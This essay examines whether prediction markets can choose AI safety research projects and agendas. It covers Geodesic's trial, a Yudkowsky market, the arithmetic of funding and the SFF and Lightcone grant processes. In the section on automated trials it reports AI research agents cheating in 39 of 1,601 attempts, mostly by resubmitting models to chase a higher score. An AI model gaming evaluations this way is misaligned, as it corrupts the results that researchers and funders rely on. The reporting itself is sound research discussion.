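Before trading ended, a commenter asked whether Geodesic would pick some projects at random, the standard remedy for the problems caused by cancelled bets. Geodesic declined, arguing that the known problems of decision markets shouldn't arise because the options were all of the same kind, the market itself would determine the choice, and the mentors were trading too, as Hanson recommends.

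The argument deals with part of the problem, because prices are less likely to miss something that affects the decision if mentors trade on what they know. But Manifold still cancelled the bets on the six rejected projects, so the usual weakness of cancelled bets remained. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* reports that in Manifold's markets on Kamala Harris's choice of running mate, traders even lost a small fee on cancelled bets.

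The mentors also had unusual power over the results, since a mentor who bet on a paper appearing within nine months could help the students finish it or post it early. Betting on one's own project may be a useful incentive to complete it, but the price then partly reflects which project the mentor wants to supervise. That may be useful for predicting whether a project will succeed, because an enthusiastic mentor probably does help, but it is different from information about whether the idea is good.

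### Votes as a target

Another commenter thought this trial was harmless but worried about LessWrong votes becoming a common measure of success. People would then learn to exploit the forum's voting system and moderation rules, which would lower the quality of posts and create more work for moderators.

One of the organisers, who posts as JasonB, replied that the researchers gained no more from a popular post than any other author would. Traders who had bet on a high score might be tempted to inflate it, but those who had bet on a low score had the opposite incentive, and both sites prohibited such manipulation. If somebody seriously distorted a metric, the organisers would cancel that market. He agreed that research futarchy would need better metrics if it became common.

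His reply about cheating is persuasive for a trial with nine proposals and no real money. But even if nobody cheats, choosing projects by their predicted votes can favour work that appeals to the forum's readers. JasonB accepted that some weak research might make a catchy post, and gave this as one reason for using several metrics. However, two of the five metrics were votes on the same post, so a catchy project could do well on both.

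Publishing the proposals had at least one benefit that didn't depend on the prices. A reader suggested a ready-made set of tasks for *Online Learning for Research Sabotage Mitigation* and described its drawbacks. The project wasn't selected, but it received technical advice that a private application might not have attracted.

### Averaging chances that depend on one another

Bolton Bailey, who had turned Dynomight's coin example into a real market, noticed a flaw in how Geodesic combined the forecasts. The forecasts for conference acceptance and citations applied only if there was a paper, but Geodesic averaged them with the chance of a paper as though they were all the same kind of number.

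In Bailey's example, project A is likely to produce a paper of uncertain quality. Project B will probably produce nothing, but if it does produce a paper, the paper is certain to do well. The table leaves out the forum votes, which he assumed were equal.

| | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of acceptance if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of ten citations if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
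| **Average of these three, as Geodesic calculated it** | **60%** | **73%** |
| Overall chance of acceptance | 40% | 20% |
| Overall chance of ten citations | 40% | 20% |
| **Average of the chance of a paper and the two overall chances** | **53%** | **20%** |

Project A is more likely than project B to produce a paper, get one accepted and reach ten citations, but Geodesic's rule picks project B. The correct calculation multiplies each conditional chance by the chance of a paper before taking the average.

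Geodesic confirmed that B would win and agreed that the multiplied version probably made more sense, but kept the simple average so that anyone could see at a glance which project was ahead. The organisers thought such cases were unlikely, because a small team can fairly easily produce a paper in nine months but would find it much harder to reach ten citations.

Some algebra supports them on this point. With two conditional metrics, the rule can prefer a project that is worse on every count only if the better project's conditional chances average more than half the worse project's chance of a paper. If the worse project has a 90% chance of a paper, the better one would need conditional chances averaging above 45%, which is high for leading conferences and early citations. The rule can still choose the wrong project when each is ahead on at least one count.

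The organisers' answer doesn't cover the forum votes, which have the same structure. Under the published rules, Manifold cancels bets on the 150-vote target if a project misses the 50-vote target, and reaching 50 votes is not a near certainty. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of reaching 50 votes and, if it does, a 30% chance of reaching 150. Another has a 20% chance of reaching 50 and, if it does, a 75% chance of reaching 150. The first project is more likely to reach each target, with an overall chance of 150 votes of 18%, compared with 15% for the second. But its two forecasts add up to 90 and the second project's to 95, so the rule gives the second project more credit.

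One trader opened a separate market that listed the projects' overall chances of conference acceptance together. Geodesic could have asked for overall chances from the start. Traders would then have had to combine the steps themselves, but the organisers could have safely added up the prices. Geodesic could also have kept the conditional questions and multiplied the prices in a spreadsheet, which would have worked equally well.

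### Results so far

The results for forum votes and papers should have been available by September 2026, but Geodesic does not appear to have published any for the three selected projects. Nobody outside the team can yet say how accurate the forecasts were. The projects may still have succeeded, since a team can produce a paper without reporting on the market that selected its project. The conference and citation results may not be final until 2027.

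The trial will yield at most 15 results from three projects, and fewer if a project misses a target that others depend on. These results can show whether the forecasts were badly wrong, but not whether the market chose better projects than the mentors would have, because Geodesic didn't run any of the other proposals for comparison. Geodesic could have learned a little more, at no extra expense, by asking each mentor to record a first choice before trading began. If the market had agreed with all three mentors, a funder would know that the market had made no difference to the decision.

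### Betting on why AI turned out well

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, opened a Manifold market called *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* The market closes in 2200 and offers 15 explanations, plus an option for any other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An outcome is "okay" if humanity achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible future and people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

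Yudkowsky defined "okay" but gave no general rule for choosing between explanations. A commenter on Manifold pointed to the rule in the market that had inspired Yudkowsky's. That rule was to pick the option closest to the reason "why we didn't all die", or a mixture if several reasons contributed. Somebody would therefore have to identify the cause of a success that happened only once. Traders in a side market on Manifold gave a 29% chance that Yudkowsky's market would be cancelled.

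Some of the explanations resemble research agendas, and their prices have changed a lot. The table shows the prices on Manifold when 559 people had traded and when 593 had.

| Reason for an okay outcome | 559 traders | 593 traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A simple training method makes AI reliably kind | 17% | 19% |
| Progress is slow enough to fix problems as they appear | 8% | 18% |
| Something not on the list | 8% | 16% |
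| Ordinary alignment work is easier than Yudkowsky expects | 15% | 9% |
| AI systems do the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
| A new kind of AI proves much easier to align | 9% | 6% |

These prices are easy to misread as advice. A LessWrong reader once sorted the options by what they would require of people and found that, excluding the unlisted reasons, 74% of the probability was on outcomes that depended mostly on luck. The same reader warned that every figure is conditional on a good outcome, so if good outcomes are very unlikely, the most likely route to one may still be a bad plan. The prices also don't measure how much difference an extra researcher would make. For example, slow progress could be the most likely reason for success even if no alignment researcher can affect it.

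A commenter objected that the forecasts would be worse than usual because "you can't collect if you're dead". That objection is stronger against a market on whether AI will kill everyone than against Yudkowsky's. His market pays only if things go well, so traders are owed nothing if things go badly. But payment depends on a verdict on how much of the best possible future humanity achieved, and that could take longer than any trader's lifetime. Another commenter called the market a "keynesian beauty contest".

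Small bets could also move some prices a lot. One trader calculated that three mana would raise an option from 0% to 10%, although the whole market then held about 150,000 mana. Another reported buying one option up from 1% to 8%. Yudkowsky warned that splitting good outcomes into many detailed stories makes people assign them more total probability. A market comparing research agendas could have a similar bias if it listed one school's work as five options and a rival's as one.

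One trader urged another to sell his shares and use the mana on questions that would resolve sooner. The second trader refused, saying he bet mainly to inform people who influence research. If those people read the prices, other traders have the same reason to bet on the agendas they want to promote.

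## Could a market rank whole AI safety research agendas?

Geodesic's traders compared projects that a small team could finish in nine months. A research agenda may run for a decade, involve rival groups and change its methods several times, and the danger it addresses may not exist yet. Nobody appears to have used a market to decide which whole agendas to fund.

Supporters can argue that few people compare agendas without a market. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked into alignment prizes in 2022, passed on an estimate that between zero and five people were explicitly arguing that some alignment agendas were worth more than others. A market would pay for such arguments, including from people who think a popular agenda is hopeless but won't say so to colleagues who may review their next grant. The market wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful. On the bell-curve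 model used earlier, a ranking with a correlation of only 0.1 with agendas' true worth gets a funder a tenth of the gain from always picking the best. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the technology investor Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make, expects its 2026 rounds to distribute $20–40 million, so even a small improvement in how that money is spent could easily be worth more than a market would cost.

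Doubters can reply that nobody knows whether the correlation is 0.1 or zero. A published price could also be self-fulfilling if it steered students away from low-priced agendas. And a funder comparing only a dozen agendas could ask a judge instead of running a market.

### Bets that pay only if AI goes well

A contract on whether an agenda helped humanity through the arrival of advanced AI has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's market, because its price is conditional on survival. The agendas most likely to have succeeded if people survive may not be the ones that most improve the chance of survival.

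Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe. Without further research, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard one. Agenda A improves methods that already work fairly well. Agenda B is aimed at the hard case and is unlikely to succeed. The funder can afford only one.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it succeeds, easy case | 60% | 20% |
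| Chance that it succeeds, hard case | 0% | 20% |
| What success does | Raises survival from 90% to 92% in the easy case | Raises survival from 10% to 50% in the hard case |
| Overall chance of survival if funded | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| Gain from funding it | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| Fair price of "it succeeded", given survival | 55 cents | 26 cents |

The market ranks A first, at more than twice B's price, although B adds nearly seven times as much to the chance of survival. A's price is high because most surviving futures are easy ones, where A usually succeeds but hardly affects the chance of survival.

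The contract could instead pay only if humanity survived because of the agenda. If an agenda never does harm, the fair price is then d/(s + d), where s is the chance of survival without the agenda and d is how much the agenda adds to it. This price rises with d, so it ranks the agendas correctly, with A at about 1 cent and B at about 7 cents. But the judge would have to know what would have happened without the agenda, and the formula fails for agendas that can backfire. An agenda that saves humanity in 4% of futures and destroys it in 6% lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points. Its contract is still worth about 8 cents, more than B's, because nobody settles bets in the futures where the agenda destroys humanity.

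A funder can avoid these distortions by settling the market within months, using a judge's estimate of how much each agenda changes humanity's chance of survival. Traders then get paid regardless of what happens later, but they are forecasting the judge's opinion.

### The value of the next dollar

Even a correct ranking of agendas can mislead a funder about how to divide her money, because an excellent agenda may already have all the money it can use.

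The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method that takes this into account. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, evaluators called recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, based on how much he wants to rely on each, and software turns all the curves into proposed grants.

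Suppose the first dollar given to agenda A does 10 units of good, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first dollar given to agenda B does only 6 units, but the value falls steadily to zero at $3 million. A ranking based on the first dollar puts A first. However, a funder with $1 million does the most good by giving each agenda $500,000, at which point the next dollar would do 5 units of good on either one. This split does 30% more good than giving everything to A.

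Curves drawn separately for each agenda still don't show how agendas depend on one another. Suppose one agenda tries to detect deceptive AI systems, another tries to correct them, and each is useless without the other. Each has a 10% chance of success without a grant and a 50% chance with one. Funding either alone raises the chance that both succeed from 1% to 5%, a gain of four points. Funding both raises it to 25%, a gain of 24. If funding a third agenda gains ten points against a separate danger, a funder who funds the top two agendas ranked by individual gain gets 14 points, rather than the 24 from funding detection and correction together.

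A market could list combinations of agendas, but ten agendas make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far too many for a few dozen traders. A more practical approach is to ask traders about specific next steps, such as "$1 million more for detection, given what others are already funding", and to rerun the market after each round of grants.

### Thirty traders, two opinions

The overlap in what alignment researchers read limits how much a crowd of them can add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

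n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 30 traders and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.9. Doubling the number of traders from the same circle only raises it to 2.0. A statistician or security engineer from outside might add more than thirty extra alignment researchers, even if she understood the agendas less well.

Many alignment researchers work on the agendas they would be ranking. Banning them from the whole market would remove much of its knowledge, so the funder would probably have to settle for banning them from questions about their own agendas and publishing their connections.

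Traders' investments are among the connections worth publishing. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of some major AI safety funders depends heavily on the value of AI companies. A trader who holds shares in one of these companies might not want a high price on an agenda that would slow that company down.

### Disagreement about the danger

AI safety researchers also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Suppose half of a panel thinks the main danger is AI systems that deceive their makers, and the other half thinks it is people misusing obedient systems. The panel rates three agendas out of 100.

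| Agenda | If deception is the main danger | If misuse is the main danger | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting deception | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Preventing misuse | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| General testing of AI systems | 55 | 55 | 55 |

General testing ranks first on average, although neither half of the panel ranks it first. It is still the right choice for a funder who can back only one agenda and thinks the two dangers are equally likely. If she thinks the chance that deception is the main danger is above 56%, she should back the work on detecting it instead. She can't tell this from a single market price, because the price weights the two views by who happened to trade.

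With a separate market for each stated view, traders would estimate how good an agenda is if that view is correct, and the funder would then weight the results herself. This would also ease a problem with self-resolving markets, which need traders to start from the same beliefs. But each market would have fewer traders, and someone would have to judge agendas on an assumption she may reject. If each school appointed its own judge instead, that judge would probably favour the school's own projects.

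SFF does something similar by running a Main Track alongside tracks for fairness and freedom, each with its own recommenders. It also averages all the recommenders' curves into an extra, artificial one. The table gives the 2025 recommendations for four organisations.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all recommenders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project (forecasts of AI development) | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |
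| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (risks from superhuman AI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI (technical safety research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| METR (tests of AI systems' abilities) | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |

These differences don't directly measure disagreement. A track has less reason to support a group that another track is already funding. Also, two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so a conflict of interest may have kept that track's figure low. The table does show that the way a funder combines opinions can matter as much as the opinions. The artificial average produced a larger recommendation for FAR AI than the three tracks' recommendations combined.

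SFF reports that recommenders often crossed the boundaries between tracks, and those on the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million rather than the expected $2–4 million. Markets that each assume a stated view could have the same problem if traders ignored the assumption and bet on their overall opinion.

### Replacing forecasts with trials

If AI systems can carry out a proposal cheaply, the funder may not need a forecast of its results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear.

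For each fault, five AI research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained a small model with each method for about half an hour, and scored it on several public tests of the fault. A separate check excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the model trained with the top-scoring method also outscored the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

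The team also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 human researchers. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The automated search beat the best human idea for each fault after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

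For three of the seven faults in Chen and colleagues' study, no human idea that passed the abilities check scored above zero, so a market would have been ranking ideas that didn't work. They also started 30 automated runs from the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. The choice of starting point may not be worth much money when a search can try hundreds of methods.

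Running five AI researchers for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, at the study's figure of $4 an hour each, plus computing costs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. At these prices, testing thirty such ideas makes more sense than paying people to bet on them. But trials also need auditing. The team caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the AI researcher resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

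The approach works less well on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model fees. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

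The way the agents failed is a reason to doubt rankings of agendas based on automated trials. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A funder who saw only the negative result might drop a good agenda because the agent had tested it badly, and this risk would be greatest for ambitious agendas. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers and plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

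Some agendas will stay out of reach of such trials even if the agents improve, because nobody has a test to run:

- supervising AI systems on work that people can't judge, and getting them to report what they know;
- failures that are very rare, or that appear only in systems more capable than today's;
- theories of agents and concepts, such as infrabayesianism, until they make a prediction about a real system;
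- work on laws and institutions, whose effects depend on what governments do.

If funders rely on trials, they may therefore shift money towards work on faults that already have a test. Forecasts remain useful for the agendas on this list and for experiments too expensive to run on every idea. Chen and colleagues, building on work by Wen and colleagues, suggest training AI forecasters to choose which long experiments to run. Cheap trials would give these forecasters a track record, but only on the kind of question that trials can answer.

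### How funders choose now

A market only has to be better than the method it replaces. In 2026, SFF's recommenders had about 200 proposals to consider and were told to expect 30 hours of work. That allows about nine minutes per proposal, or 36 minutes each if they spent all their time on the 50 on which they had to form an opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender several times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

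*SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of the 2026 recommenders, gives a rare inside estimate of the quality of SFF's grants. It puts their value at "probably over half" of what a better system would achieve with the same budget, though this is one person's impression. The essay also reports that some recommenders' curves didn't express their views. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the essayist objected. Another recommender, possibly that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context. SFF's operator disputed several of the essay's other complaints.

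Foundations instead have permanent staff who follow the same organisations from year to year. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that this makes them faster, better informed and more able to steer the groups they fund, while SFF's recommenders spend effort competing to please the funder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, counters in the same essay that foundation staff share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front, whereas evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another. A market would let anyone join in this criticism by betting that an evaluator is wrong.

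Habryka has since launched Lightcone Commons, his own version of SFF's method. It aimed to direct about $20 million in its first round and has now decided those grants. According to his launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators receive 2% of the money they recommend and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator whose recommendations lead to $1 million in grants therefore earns $20,000, whether or not the work succeeds. This rewards evaluators for persuading funders, whereas a market with independent judges would reward them for predicting what the judges decide.

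Regranting lets chosen individuals approve grants themselves. SFF has 30 to 40 of them, called speculators, who approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026 to get money to applicants quickly. Governments use more traditional grant programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI justified its contribution to the project partly by the need for research that would still matter if today's leading methods stop working. That is an argument for funding research based on different views of the problem, which a single ranking discourages.

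Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of what the grants chosen by these methods achieved. Evidence from academic reviewing suggests that a different panel would often choose differently. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Finished papers are probably easier to judge than agendas.

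A survey of researchers would be the cheapest alternative. In the replication studies, surveys predicted results nearly as well as markets did, so a funder should pay extra for a market on agendas only if it outperforms a survey of the same people.

### A design that a funder could try

Suppose a funder has $6 million and uses a market to rank twelve possible next steps that cost $1 million each. A large agenda can appear twice, once for its first million and once for its second.

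1. The funder publishes a short description of each step and two views of the danger. If an AI system can test any of a proposal's claims cheaply, she runs the test first and publishes the result.
2. Thirty traders, at least a third of them from outside AI safety, declare their employers, grants and investments. Nobody may trade on a question that involves her own agenda.
3. Each trader first answers a survey. The market then opens on every pair of steps under each view: "If this view is right, which of these two would the panel say does more good?" Twelve steps make 66 pairs, so two views give 132 questions.
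4. After trading ends, the funder draws 20 questions at random. Five judges with no stake in either step spend four hours on each question and write down their verdicts before seeing any prices. The majority verdict settles the bets, and bets on the other 112 questions pay nothing.
5. A step's score under each view is its average forecast chance of beating the other eleven. The funder weights the two lists by her own beliefs, checks for steps that depend on each other, and decides.

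Random audits remove the traders' incentive to steer the decision, and with pairwise questions the judges don't have to agree on what a score of 70 means. The illustrative figures below use the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, with b, the sum that scales payments, set at $2,000 per audited question.

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Judges: 20 questions × 5 judges × 4 hours | $60,000 |
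| Flat fees: 30 traders × 20 hours | $90,000 |
| Most the funder can lose to traders | $28,000 |
| Staff, software and identity checks | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$228,000** |

This is 3.8% of the $6 million, compared with the 5% that Lightcone Commons charges for evaluators and platform together. Suppose each trader can lose at most $100 per audited question, which she can cover from her flat fee. One trader could then move a forecast from 50% to only about 52%, but all thirty together could move it to 89%.

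The bets would be a weak incentive. If the forecasts move from 50% to 75% and are right three times in four, the traders earn about $5,200 in total, or $174 each. Traders would read the proposals mainly for the flat fee, and the market might add nothing to the survey. The funder could raise b, but traders would then have to risk more money to move the forecasts as far.

The weakest assumption is that the judges' verdicts correlate with which agendas reduce the danger. Four hours is much longer than SFF's recommenders can spend on a proposal, but a judge still can't observe what an agenda will achieve against AI systems that nobody has built. The funder can have a second panel repeat some of the audits, and frequent disagreement would show that the verdicts are unreliable. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, though, because both panels may have learned the same mistakes from the same people.
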